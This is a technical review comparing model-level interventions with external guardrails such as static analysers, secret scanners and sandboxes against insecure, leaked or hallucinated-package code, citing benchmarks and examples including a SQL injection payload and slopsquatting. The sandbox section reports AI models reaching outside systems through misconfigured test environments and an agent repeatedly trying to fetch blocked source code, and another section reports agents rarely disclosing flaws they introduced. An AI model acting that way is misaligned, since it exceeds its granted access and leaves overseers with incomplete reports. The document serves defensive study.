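# Changing the Model or Checking Its Output: Internal Interventions and External Guardrails for Harmful Code

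## What is harmful code output, and where can it be stopped?

Developers now commonly use large language models to write code. A developer describes what a program should do, and the model either suggests a few lines in the editor or works as a coding agent, which reads the existing project, edits files, runs commands and tests the result. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) cites a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, 68% of whom used such agents daily at work, and a statement by Google that agents generate 75% of its new code.

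Code written by a language model is harmful if attackers can exploit it, or if it leaks a secret, copies protected code, helps carry out an attack, or does damage when it runs. There are two broad ways to prevent this. An internal intervention changes the model's weights (the numbers set during training that determine what it writes) or its activations (the intermediate values it computes while writing). An external check leaves the model unchanged and inspects, blocks or contains its code.

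### Five harms and who bears them

The most common harm is vulnerable code written in response to an ordinary request. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave Kimi-K3, a Chinese model, the specification of a Java service that imports an archive of files in YAML, a text format for structured data. Kimi-K3 read eleven files for context, wrote a class of 207 lines and tested it with 33 checks of its own. The class passed all 14 of the researchers' hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. It used the YAML library's default loader, which creates whatever Java objects the uploaded file names, so an attacker can use a crafted file to choose which objects the server creates. Two other models wrote the same feature with the library's safe loader. Flaws like this one hurt the application's users, whose data the attacker may reach, and the company that runs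 it. The company has a reason to look for them, but not a pressing one on the day the feature ships, because the import works and any harm to the company comes later, if at all.

A reproduced credential harms its owner, who may have no connection with the user or the model's provider. For example, a model filling in a configuration file might write, instead of a placeholder, a working cloud access key that it memorised from a public repository. The user loses nothing and so has no motive to look for a stranger's key. But companies scan their code to protect their own keys, and the same scan can pick up other people's.

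Models can also copy licensed code. A developer who asks for a sorting routine might receive a nearly word-for-word copy of a function from a project under the GNU General Public License, without the notice that the licence requires. The copyright holder loses control of the work, and a user who ships the copy unknowingly takes on a legal risk, so users have some reason to check. Current models do recall code on this scale. When security experts working with Wu and colleagues audited 120 failed runs, they found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced a project's original implementation from memory, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the most verbatim copies of the six models. The auditors were looking for causes of security failures rather than licence breaches, but the same copying can lead to both.

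Malicious code written on request is a different problem because the user wants the harm. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, give the example of a request for a keylogger, a program that secretly records what somebody types. They separate two measurements that much of the literature treats as one: whether a model declines such a request, and whether its code for a harmless request contains exploitable bugs. A well-written keylogger still harms third parties, and the only person who could check the code before it runs is the attacker.

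Finally, code can do damage when it runs, even with no attacker involved. For example, an agent told to clear temporary files might write a delete command with a variable that turns out to be empty, and the command could wipe the user's home directory. A list of security weaknesses may not include this mistake. The harm falls immediately on the user and anyone else whose data is on the machine, so the user has a very strong reason to want the code checked.

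### Ways to change the model

*Model editing* is a small change to a model's weights, meant to alter one behaviour without affecting the rest. A developer might find the weights that make a model prefer an unsafe function and adjust only those. Some training methods are nearly as selective. *SecureVibe* (2026) describes an earlier method, GoodVibe, that retrains only the neurons relevant to security.

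*Unlearning* changes a trained model so that it no longer reproduces chosen training data or knowledge. The developer collects examples of what the model should forget, such as a list of leaked keys, into a forget set, then trains the model to forget them while trying to preserve its other abilities.

*Activation steering* changes a model's internal activations while it writes, without changing its weights. Software adds a chosen vector (a list of numbers) to the activations to push the output in some direction, such as towards code that validates its input. The operator can vary the steering from one request to the next, or switch it off.

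### Ways to check the output

A *static analyser* looks for weaknesses in code without running it. GitHub's CodeQL, for example, can report that a program puts a user's input directly into a database query, which lets the user insert their own commands. This weakness, SQL injection, is number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of software weakness types. Analysers miss real flaws and raise false alarms.

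A *secret scanner* searches text for passwords, keys and tokens. Many services issue keys in a fixed format, which a scanner can match exactly. For other secrets, it has to rely on less certain signs, such as a long string of random characters.

A *licence filter* compares generated code with an index of public code and blocks or labels the matches. It can only find copies of code in the index.

A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that limits what running code can reach, such as files, memory or the network. It does not evaluate the code. Sun and colleagues ran their agents in containers without network access. In half of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to fetch the original source code of the project it was working on, and the sandbox blocked every attempt.

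### One suggestion from prompt to production

Suppose a company wants to add the YAML import service to its product. The first chance to stop the unsafe loader comes before anyone types a request, when the model's developer can edit or retrain the weights. Every copy of the model then includes the change.

The next place to stop harmful code is the prompt. A provider can refuse a malicious request, but has no grounds to refuse a request for an import service. The user can add a sentence about security. The agent also reads the surrounding project, which can strongly affect how secure its code is. Sun and colleagues removed security-critical passages from real C and C++ projects and had agents fill the gaps. The two tasks in each of 20 pairs differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was safe. GPT-5.6 Sol's output built and withstood a known exploit in 91% of runs when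 the similar code was safe, and in 42% when it was unsafe. Across five models, the average drop was 35 percentage points. Repairing a company's old YAML imports before using an agent is therefore a kind of check.

During generation, the provider can steer the model's activations or forbid certain constructions. Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, favours hard rules at this stage over probabilistic tools that search for bugs afterwards. After generation, the provider can still filter the text before it reaches the editor. A licence filter can run at this point because it needs only the text and the index.

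An agent then usually runs what it has written. Destructive code does its damage at this point, before any colleague has seen it, so the last defence is the sandbox or a request for the user's confirmation. The agent seldom mentions flaws in its final report. In the experiments of Sun and colleagues, three of five models never warned of the vulnerability they had introduced, and the best did so in 11.8% of cases. Yet when the researchers asked three of the models to review their own code for bugs, each found the flaw in between 64% and 76% of cases. Adding an explicit review step to the process is therefore an easy way to catch more vulnerable code.

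A secret scanner is most useful just before the code leaves the developer's machine, because a key that has entered a shared history is exposed and its owner has to cancel it. When the developer proposes the change to colleagues, automated tests and a static analyser can check it, and a person can read it. The import service would pass the functional tests, but an analyser with a rule for unsafe YAML loading would flag it. Human review is less reliable than before. Livshits points to the habit of accepting all changes by default, and Sun and colleagues describe developers who delegate whole tasks and review a shrinking share of the results. In production, a sandbox around the server can keep an attacker who exploits the flaw away from other systems, though it cannot remove the flaw.

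A provider that hosts its own model controls the weights, the generation and the first filter, and whoever receives the code controls nearly everything afterwards. The import service's code goes to a company with some interest in security, while the keylogger goes to the attacker, who will run none of the later checks. The provider has even less control over an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify, because users can also leave out the provider's filters and undo changes to the weights.

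### How to read a check's error rates

Precision and recall measure how well a check works. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real problems that raise an alarm. Suppose a model writes 1,000 functions, of which 100 are vulnerable. An analyser flags 80 functions, and 60 of those are vulnerable. Its precision is 60 out of 80, or 75%. Its recall is 60 out of 100, or 60%, because it misses the other 40 vulnerable functions.

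These figures depend on the model as well as on the analyser. Suppose an internal intervention cuts the number of vulnerable functions from 100 to 20, while the analyser still catches 60% of flaws and flags about one safe function in 45. It then raises 12 correct alarms and about 22 false ones. Recall is unchanged, but precision falls to roughly 35%, and a developer who finds that two alarms in three are false may stop reading them. The code is still safer, because only 8 vulnerable functions get past the analyser instead of 40.

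### How often models write insecure code

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) made the first systematic measurement of vulnerabilities in generated code. They wrote 89 scenarios in which a naive solution could contain a known weakness and had GitHub's Copilot, an early code-completion tool, finish them. They examined the resulting 1,689 programs with CodeQL and by hand, and found that about 40% were vulnerable. The figure is now only of historical interest, because Copilot at that time completed short snippets and the researchers did not test whether the programs worked.

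Newer studies run the code and attack it. Their oracle, the test they treat as the truth about whether code is secure, is a working exploit. von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025) explain in *AutoBaxBuilder* that a successful exploit demonstrates the flaw through observable behaviour, so in principle it raises no false alarms. A failed exploit is much weaker evidence that code is secure because, in the words of Livshits, "not found" often just means "not reached". The secure-and-functional rate, the share of outputs that both do the task and pass the security oracle, is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share that are actually secure and functional.

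Wu and colleagues published the broadest current figures in October 2026. They took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the affected code from each project, and had agents rewrite it at three scales: a function, a file, or a larger part of the source tree. The 450 tasks cover seven programming languages, and their specifications never mention security. Six frontier agents produced working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. The best model, Claude Fable 5, produced working code that also passed the security tests in 25.1% of tasks, and the others did so in 16.4% to 24.7%. For 252 of the 450 tasks, no model produced a secure solution.

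Models do better on the 392 tasks in *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025), which focus on backends, the server side of web applications. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) quotes Claude Opus 4.5's results from the BaxBench leaderboard as of October 2026, when the model was already several releases old. The table shows these alongside Wu and colleagues' figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, with and without a general reminder to write secure code.

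| Benchmark | Model | Security reminder | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last Secure Code Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | no | 89.1% | 24.7% |
| Last Secure Code Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | yes | 87.6% | 46.2% |
| BaxBench | Claude Opus 4.5 | no | 86.2% | 56.1% |
| BaxBench | Claude Opus 4.5 | yes | 84.7% | 66.1% |

Without a reminder, about 35% of the working programs in the BaxBench row can be exploited, compared with about 72% in the row for GPT-5.6 Sol. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of tasks. Wu and colleagues started from places where human programmers had made a serious mistake, and selected the public cases for difficulty, preferring large projects and long repairs. Their rates describe the risk in such places, not the share of all generated code that is unsafe. Other sets of hard tasks give similarly low results. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security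 Research for AI Coding Agents*, a 2026 survey, reports a best rate of 23.8% on SecureVibeBench, which uses 105 historical flaws in C and C++ projects. Task choice also matters for web backends. Von Arx and colleagues measured 60% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet on BaxBench and 36% on 40 new applications of the same type.

Farinha objects to the usual reading of such scores because a model given no security requirements has to guess which ones apply, so a low score mixes inability with a failure to guess. The reminders partly support this, since one added sentence nearly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's rate. But they do not eliminate the failures. Even with a BaxBench prompt that names the exact weaknesses the benchmark's exploits target, which no ordinary user could write, Claude Opus 4.5 reached only 68.6%.

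The remaining flaws are more common in some categories than in others. In the runs without a reminder, Wu and colleagues found that 34% of attempts produced working and secure code when the danger was a memory error, which a careful programmer prevents with a local check. Rates were lower where security depended on a policy that the specification never stated: about 18% for who may perform which actions, 15% for which inputs to reject, and below 3% for which data a response may reveal or which addresses a server may contact. Even with the reminder, the rates for data exposure and forbidden addresses remained among the lowest.

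## Which harms can a deterministic check catch reliably?

A deterministic check follows fixed rules, so it always gives the same code the same verdict, but those rules can miss the same flaw every time. How often the verdict is right depends largely on the kind of harm.

### What makes a check reliable

A deterministic check is reliable when three conditions hold. First, the harm must be visible in the code's text or in what it does when it runs. Second, the checker needs a source of information that distinguishes harmful code from harmless code, such as a live service that shows which keys work, a registry of existing packages or, for a licence filter, an index of public code. Third, that source must be hard to change, because an attacker who can add entries to the registry can make the check pass code it would otherwise flag.

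Keys in a fixed format meet all three conditions. GitHub's classic personal access tokens begin with `ghp_`, so a scanner can find them by matching text. GitHub can confirm whether a token still works, and an attacker cannot change GitHub's records.

### Why analysers must make mistakes

Most security flaws are harder to detect than a key because they depend on what a program does when it runs. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, states that no method can answer a question about this behaviour correctly for every program, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

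For example, no analyser can detect SQL injection perfectly. We can extend any program that never touches a database by adding a final line that puts the user's input directly into a database query. The extended program is open to SQL injection only if the original program finishes, because otherwise the final line never runs. A perfect analyser could therefore determine, for any program, whether it finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this.

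An analyser that always gives a verdict must therefore be wrong about some programs. Its designers can have it raise an alarm whenever it cannot prove that code is safe, which will flag some safe programs, or only when it detects a flaw, which will miss some unsafe ones.

The theorem does not establish how often these mistakes happen, so an analyser could still be right about nearly all the programs people write. In practice, the number of ways a program can run is a more immediate problem. Livshits points out that large projects have too many combinations of inputs, settings and dependencies for any tool to explore them all. Exploitable flaws often occur on the rarest paths, such as those that handle errors or those where two operations collide only with precise timing.

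### From known flaws to hidden intent

Developers can avoid these limits by checking a program's text instead of predicting its behavior. For example, the C function `gets` reads a line of input into memory without checking that it fits, so no program can use it safely on untrusted input. The C standard dropped it in 2011. A tool that bans `gets` only has to find the name in the code. Someone could disguise the call to get past the tool, but a model that uses `gets` by mistake is unlikely to disguise it.

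Few functions are as clearly unsafe as `gets`. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule in the analyser Semgrep that flags servers accepting connections on every network interface. The BaxBench tasks require this setting because the tests reach each server from outside its container. When models received Semgrep's alerts during generation, they removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases. The rule had matched the text correctly, but the setting was not a flaw in that context.

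Dependencies with known flaws are a better fit for fixed rules. Many projects have a lock file that records the exact version of every package they use. A dependency checker compares these versions with a database of published flaws, and an attacker would have to get an entry withdrawn to defeat it. The checker cannot find unpublished flaws, and it cannot always determine whether the project runs the flawed part of a package, because that again depends on behaviour. But the database keeps gaining entries, so the checker can catch flaws published after a model's training, which the model's weights contain nothing about.

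Missing authorisation is much harder to check. Suppose a web application returns an invoice to anyone who supplies its number. An analyser can detect that the code never checks who is asking, but the same code would be fine for a public price list. Whether the missing check is a flaw depends on the company's policy, which may not be written down. A company can make some of these flaws detectable by requiring every page to call an authorisation function unless the page is on a list of public pages. A simple tool can enforce that rule, but it cannot check whether the function lets the right people in.

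Business-logic flaws have the same problem. If a shop's code accepts an order for minus three books and refunds the price, it contains no dangerous function, and only somebody who knows how the shop should work can recognise the mistake. A test can catch it, but only if somebody thought of negative orders. Lunghi and colleagues list both missing authorisation and business-logic flaws among the weaknesses that pattern rules cannot detect.

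Intent often isn't visible in the code. A program that encrypts every file in a folder could be a backup tool or ransomware, depending on what the person asking for it plans to do. That person can easily describe the request differently.

| Harm | Visible? | Source of truth | Can an attacker change it cheaply? | Reliability of a fixed check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency version with a known flaw | Yes, in the lock file | Database of published flaws | No | High for published flaws |
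| Function that is never safe | Yes, in the text | List of banned functions | No | High |
| Key in a fixed format | Yes, in the text | The service that issued it | No | High |
| Invented package name | Yes, in the text | Package registry | Yes, by registering the name | High until somebody registers it |
| Damage while code runs | Yes, as it happens | Limits set by the operator | Not if the sandbox is sound | High with the right settings |
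| Missing authorisation | Partly | Company policy, often unwritten | No, but the checker rarely has it | Low |
| Business-logic flaw | Rarely | How the business should work | No, but the checker rarely has it | Low |
| Malicious intent | Rarely | The requester's purpose | Yes, by rewording the request | Low |

### Invented package names

Most programs rely on packages, which developers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can collect the made-up names by asking the same models ordinary programming questions, register one, and upload malware under it. Anyone who follows the model's advice will then install the malware. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

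Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes an early experiment by Bar Lanyado, who noticed models repeatedly recommending a nonexistent package called `huggingface-cli`. Lanyado registered a harmless package under that name and counted 30,000 downloads in three months, although the count does not show how many came from a model's advice.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, made the first large measurement of how often models invent package names. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models and asked each model which packages its code needed. Of the 2.23 million packages named, 19.7% did not exist. The average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. When the researchers ran 500 of the affected prompts ten more times, 43% of the invented names came back every time. This helps attackers, who need a name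 that future users will also receive.

Strong models now invent package names at about the rate of the best models of 2024. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model, was no worse than the others. The comparison with 2024 is loose because Churilov counted names in install commands and import statements, while most of the earlier figures came from follow-up questions. Small models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some with fewer than two billion parameters. Giving the models relevant entries from a package database lowered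 the average to 11.5%, on a smaller sample.

Researchers disagree about how useful the remaining names are to attackers. *WildCode Revisited* (2025), which examined code from real conversations with chatbots, found that newer models mostly made one-off mistakes instead of repeating the same invented name. But Churilov found 104 names that all five models invented. These were less than 5% of the distinct invented names in that study but accounted for about 42% of the times a model used one. An attacker who registered a few of them could therefore reach users of several companies' models.

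### Why a registry lookup fails

The obvious check, rejecting any package name that is not in the registry, works only until an attacker registers the name. Before that, the package manager would report an error anyway, but the check can still help by removing an invented name from a project before an attacker claims it. Once the name is registered, the check passes the package even if it contains malware. Registration is free, and according to Churilov, neither PyPI nor npm reviews first-time uploads.

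Attackers have not yet claimed most of the available names. Of 2,282 names that did not exist when Churilov's models produced them, someone had registered 25 about six months later. At least one of those packages contained malware, and Churilov did not inspect most of the others. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had previously found and removed malware.

The lookup performs much worse on small models that people run on their own computers. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the names these models invent already exist on PyPI, as low-quality packages or lookalikes of popular ones. This is consistent with Churilov's 1%, which excludes names that were already registered when the model wrote them.

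A better check uses the date the package was first registered. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) counts a name as invented if it was first registered after the model's training data ended, since the model could not have learned about a package that did not yet exist. An attacker cannot defeat this check by registering the name later, because the registration cannot be backdated. However, the rule also flags legitimate new packages and passes malicious ones registered before the cutoff. A company can be stricter and allow only approved packages, but then someone has to maintain the list.

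A provider can also apply the lookup while the model is writing. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that watches for a `pip install` command, which installs a Python package. Once the command begins, the software blocks every token (a short fragment of text) that could not lead to one of the 706,618 names on its copy of the PyPI list. The model can finish a name only when it matches a complete entry. This cut invented names after `pip install` to zero in all five models tested and slowed generation by 7% to 28%. The method guarantees only that a name is on the list, so a malicious package on PyPI still gets through. The model also has to choose a listed name, which may be the wrong package for the task. The software does not cover names in other places, such as a project's requirements file.

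### Training models not to invent names

Changing the model could prevent harm that the lookup misses, because a name the model never writes can't cause harm, regardless of who owns it. In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues tried this by fine-tuning (further training) two models on their own answers with the invented names filtered out. The share of invented names fell sharply in both, but one model's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, fell by half. In the *PackMonitor* study, Liu and colleagues found that the fine-tuned models often failed to follow the required output format.

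Newer methods change the model more selectively. *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a form of unlearning that treats each part of an answer differently. The model writes code and lists the packages it needs, and software looks up each name on PyPI. Training then makes the invented names less likely and the real names more likely, while keeping the surrounding text close to what it was. When a prompt stops producing invented names, the model rewords it and the process continues, so that the model does not just memorise the right answers to a few prompts.

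Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) change even less in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*. Their method, BOUND, finds the five weight matrices that most affect whether the model chooses a real or an invented package name, and trains a small add-on for each.

| Method | Model | Invented names, before → after | Coding score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
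| Fine-tuning | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 16.1% → 2.7% | 51.4% → 25.3% |
| Fine-tuning | CodeLlama 7B | 26.3% → 10.3% | 19.6% → 16.4% |
| Unlearning | DeepSeek Coder 7B | 21.2% → 2.6% | 67.0% → 68.6% |
| Unlearning | DeepSeek Coder 16B | 27.8% → 6.1% | 77.4% → 73.2% |
| BOUND, when writing code | Average of three models | 26.2% → 22.8% | Changed by 1.4 points or less |

The tests differ between methods, so only the changes within each row are meaningful. The unlearning results look best, but the researchers trained on 20 prompts and tested only on 40 rewordings of them. BOUND's test was harder. When the models recommended packages for tasks they had not trained on, BOUND cut the share of invented names by 65%, from 44.2% to 15.3%. The share fell by only 13% when the same models wrote code, so training a model to recommend real packages evidently does much less to stop it from importing invented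 ones.

A low rate of invented package names can also be misleading. When Liu, Zhao and colleagues tried ROME, an older editing method, on Llama-3.1, the share of invented names in its code fell to zero. The share of answers with a real package also fell to zero, because the edited model had stopped naming packages.

Unlearning also has the same weakness as the registry lookup. If an attacker registers an invented package name before training begins, the software labels it as real, and training makes the model more likely to recommend it. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues call this oracle poisoning, and advise developers to audit their copy of the registry before training. A poisoned name could be harder to remove from a model than from a list, because the model may need another round of training.

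All these experiments used models with at most 16 billion parameters, whose invention rates before training were far higher than the 3.6% to 5.0% of Churilov's stronger models. The experiments show that training can reduce invention in weak models, but not that it would do so in the strongest ones.

### How a sandbox contains damage

A sandbox lets a program run and allows or refuses each action as the program attempts it, so it doesn't have to predict what the program will do. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the sandbox only has to compare one request at a time with a fixed rule.

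On Linux, most sandboxes are containers, which use features of the kernel, the core of the operating system. The operator chooses which folders the program can see and which of those it can change. The kernel hides other running programs from it, limits its memory and processor time, and blocks dangerous system calls, which are a program's requests to the kernel. The operator can also remove the network connection or allow only certain addresses. Containers share the computer's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape. A virtual machine gives stronger protection because it has its own kernel.

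Inside a sandbox, a delete command that goes wrong because of an empty variable can remove only the files that the operator made writable. These may include the only copy of the project, so the agent should work on a separate copy. A sandbox also does not prevent harm done through access that the operator deliberately granted. An agent with a network connection and the password to a company's live database can delete the customer records even if the sandbox works correctly.

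Failures often come from wrong settings. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (July 2026) reported that Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. A misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a review of recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. In evaluations run inside the company's sandbox tooling, the review found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside systems. It did find several wrong settings that models had used, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. In October 2026, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after its models had taken unintended actions on real websites.

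Cutting the connection stops agents from downloading packages, which they often need to do, so many operators will allow access to PyPI or npm. An agent can then install a malicious package under an invented name. The sandbox contains what the package does during that run, but the name stays in the project's dependency list, so the package will run again on colleagues' computers and the company's servers, perhaps with far fewer limits.

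Vulnerable code gets through for a different reason. A web application open to SQL injection behaves normally in the development sandbox because nobody is attacking it there. After deployment, the application needs permission to read the customer database, and an attacker who exploits the flaw uses that same permission. Each query comes from the right program and goes to the right database, so a rule about files, processes or network addresses would not block it.

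## How much insecure code do static analysers catch?

A sandbox does not stop SQL injection, so developers need to find this flaw before deployment, usually with a static analyser. In recent studies of code written by models, the share of flaws that analysers found (their recall) ranged from about 4% to 94%. An analyser can report only the flaws that its rules describe, and researchers have tested analysers on very different mixtures of flaws.

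### Three ways to find the same flaw

Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, describe a coding agent that has to let an application filter its users by email domain. The agent copies an insecure query from a popular web post. In Python, the result might look like this:

```python
domain = request.args["domain"]
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE email LIKE '" + domain + "'"
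cursor.execute(query)
```

The first line reads what a visitor typed, the second pastes it into a database query, and the third runs the query. A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` makes the condition true for every row, so the page lists every user. The safe version is `cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE email LIKE ?", (domain,))`. It sends the query and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database cannot run the text as a command.

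The simplest way to find the flaw is to match patterns in the text. A rule could search for any line that contains `SELECT`, a quotation mark and a plus sign. This is fast and works even on unfinished code. But the rule would also flag a comment containing those characters, and it would miss the flaw if the model inserted the visitor's text without a plus sign.

A more careful method first parses the program into a syntax tree, which records how its assignments, function calls and strings fit together. Bandit, a free analyser for Python, works this way. Its *B608* rule looks for SQL-like strings that the program builds by joining or formatting pieces of text. It flags the second line of the example and ignores comments. However, it does not check where the inserted text comes from, so it also flags a harmless query that inserts a fixed table name. Bandit therefore gives these alarms low confidence,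 and raises it to medium only if the program builds the string inside the call that runs it. The example builds and runs the string on separate lines, so a team that hides low-confidence alarms would not see this one.

Taint tracking follows untrusted input through the program. Each rule lists sources (where untrusted data enters), sinks (where it can do damage) and sanitisers (which make it safe). In the example, the analyser marks `domain` as tainted because it comes from a web request, passes the mark on to `query`, and raises an alarm when `query` reaches `execute`. Semgrep supports both syntax patterns and taint tracking, and its documentation describes tracking within a single function. CodeQL stores the whole program in a database and can follow data across functions and files. GitHub's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources* describes CodeQL's rule for this flaw, which looks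 for user-provided data that reaches a database query without enough sanitising.

These methods can disagree about the same code, especially when a model writes only a fragment. If the user asks for a function that takes `domain` as an argument, nothing in the function shows that the value comes from a visitor. Bandit would still flag the string, while CodeQL would normally find no source and report nothing. *Can LLMs Patch Security Issues?* (Alrashedy, Aljasser and colleagues, 2023) ran both tools on GPT-4's answers to 470 requests for Python functions. Bandit flagged 40.2% of the answers and CodeQL 17.9%. The tools also have different rules, so fragments explain only part of the gap.

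Taint tracking is limited by its lists of sources and sinks. *QLCoder* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested CodeQL's standard rules on 130 known flaws in real Java projects, counting a flaw as found if an alarm traced data through the code that the developers later patched. The standard rules found 20%. A coding agent then wrote a new CodeQL rule for each flaw, using its public description and the patch, and these rules found 80%. For one flaw, in a storage server that parsed untrusted XML, the new rule had to name the function that reads web requests, the function that parses the XML, and the setting that makes parsing safe. CodeQL can therefore trace most of these flaws when given the right lists. But the agent worked from each flaw's description and patch, so such rules are better suited to finding repeats of a known flaw than to finding new ones.

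### Why the measured rates differ so much

The best-known favourable figures are for CodeShield, Meta's open-source analyser, which the company uses in production. CodeShield first scans code with lightweight pattern matching, which takes about 60 milliseconds. If this finds something suspicious, a second tier analyses the code more thoroughly in about 300 milliseconds. Chennabasappa and colleagues report that the first tier settles about 90% of cases at Meta, typically in under 70 milliseconds. The design keeps delays short, but the second tier can only remove false alarms, because flaws that the first tier misses never reach it.

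CodeShield's reported precision is 96% and its recall 79%. These figures first appeared in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023). The researchers checked its 189 detection rules, which cover 50 types of weakness, against 50 hand-labelled model completions in each programming language.

The test's design probably raised this figure. Its prompts were made from passages of open-source code that the same rules had flagged as insecure. Some prompts gave a model the ten lines before the insecure one and asked it to continue, so a model that repeated the original mistake repeated one the rules had already caught. The rules also flag risky habits, such as calling the C function `strcpy`, rather than specific vulnerabilities. A reviewer can confirm a risky habit without working out whether an attacker could exploit it, which probably helps precision.

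Results are worse when researchers choose tasks without starting from an analyser's alarms. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) used 1,080 Python samples that GPT-4o wrote for 108 tasks, ten per task. Each task targets one type of weakness. One reviewer checked every sample for that weakness, a second checked one sample per task, and their agreement was very high. Firouzi and Ghafari found that 39% of the samples were vulnerable.

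Semgrep flagged 40% of the samples, close to the share that were actually vulnerable, but only because its false alarms and missed flaws roughly cancelled out. Only 52% of its alarms were correct, and it found only 54% of the vulnerable samples. CodeQL raised fewer alarms, of which 67% were correct, but it found only 34% of the vulnerable samples. By these figures, the two tools together would have found about 58% of the vulnerable samples, little more than Semgrep alone, because Semgrep also caught most of what CodeQL caught.

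One flaw that both tools missed was in code meant to restrict redirects to `example.com`. The code checked only the start of the address, so it could accept `https://example.com@evil.com`. A browser treats the part before the `@` as a username and goes to `evil.com`. Finding the flaw requires knowing how browsers read addresses. GPT-4o often proposed this code as secure, but found and fixed the problem when the researchers mentioned the risk of open redirects.

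Lunghi and colleagues measured the effect of task choice by running Bandit and Semgrep on three sets of Python tasks. They looked only at working programs and used a separate oracle to decide which were insecure. The first set, SecEvalPlus, has 140 tasks with security tests. Many of its weaknesses have no recognisable pattern in the code, and the analysers flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of the insecure programs, depending on the model that wrote them. The second set has 84 BaxBench tasks and uses a working exploit as the oracle. The third, RiskyPy, has 73 tasks. Its creators kept a task only if Bandit or Semgrep flagged a model's solution to it, and the analysers flagged 80.0% to 93.8% of the insecure programs in this set.

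| Code tested | Analyser | How researchers identified insecure code | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions of prompts made from flagged code | CodeShield's rules | Human review | 79% | 96% |
| 1,080 GPT-4o samples | Semgrep | Human review | 54% | 52% |
| 1,080 GPT-4o samples | CodeQL | Human review | 34% | 67% |
| SecEvalPlus | Bandit and Semgrep | Security tests | 4–6% | 75–83% |
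| BaxBench (two models) | Bandit and Semgrep | Exploits | 32–42% | 39–68% |
| RiskyPy | Bandit and Semgrep | A language model as judge | 80–94% | 48–61% |

The BaxBench row leaves out the smallest model, which wrote only 12 working programs.

The analysers achieved high recall on RiskyPy by flagging nearly everything. For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, they flagged 89.6% of working programs. Of the flagged programs, 47.6% were insecure, compared with 45.5% of all working programs, so a flag was almost no help in telling whether a program was safe. On BaxBench, the flagged programs from this model were slightly less likely to be exploitable than average.

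These results apply to fast tools with general rule sets not tuned to the projects. Lunghi and colleagues left out CodeQL because their experiment required a scan after every line of code, and CodeQL is too slow for that. In the human-reviewed samples, 67% of CodeQL's alarms were correct, while only 39% of the samples were vulnerable, so its alarms were informative. A company that can wait for a slower scan can get more useful alarms, although the scan will still miss many flaws.

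### Sending warnings back to the model

An analyser points out a problem but does not fix it, so one option is to send the warning back to the model that wrote the code. This changes neither the model's weights nor its activations, so it also works with models that developers can use only through a company's servers. In the email example, Chennabasappa and colleagues have the agent revise its query until CodeShield accepts it. They write that unsafe code never gets through this loop, but CodeShield can't guarantee that because its recall is only 79%.

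Alrashedy and colleagues' Feedback-Driven Security Patching (FDSP) adds a planning step to such a loop. The model writes a function, and Bandit reports the suspicious line and the type of problem. The model then proposes several solutions and tries to apply each one, several times if necessary, until Bandit raises no alarm or the attempts run out.

In one example, GPT-4 wrote a function that counts the rows in a database table and inserted the table's name directly into the query. The model suggested sending the name separately from the query, checking it against a list of approved names, or using a library that builds queries. The first suggestion is the standard fix for SQL injection, but it doesn't work for table names because databases accept only values sent this way. With several suggestions, the model can still succeed when the most obvious one fails.

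*PromSec* (Nazzal and Khreishah, 2024) takes a less direct approach and never shows the model the analyser's warning. An analyser counts the types of weakness in the model's code. If it finds any, software converts the code into a graph, and a separate neural network alters the graph to remove weaknesses while preserving what the program does. The software turns the graph back into code, and the language model writes a prompt that could have produced that code. The model then answers the new prompt, and the cycle repeats until the count is close to zero or a fixed number of rounds has passed.

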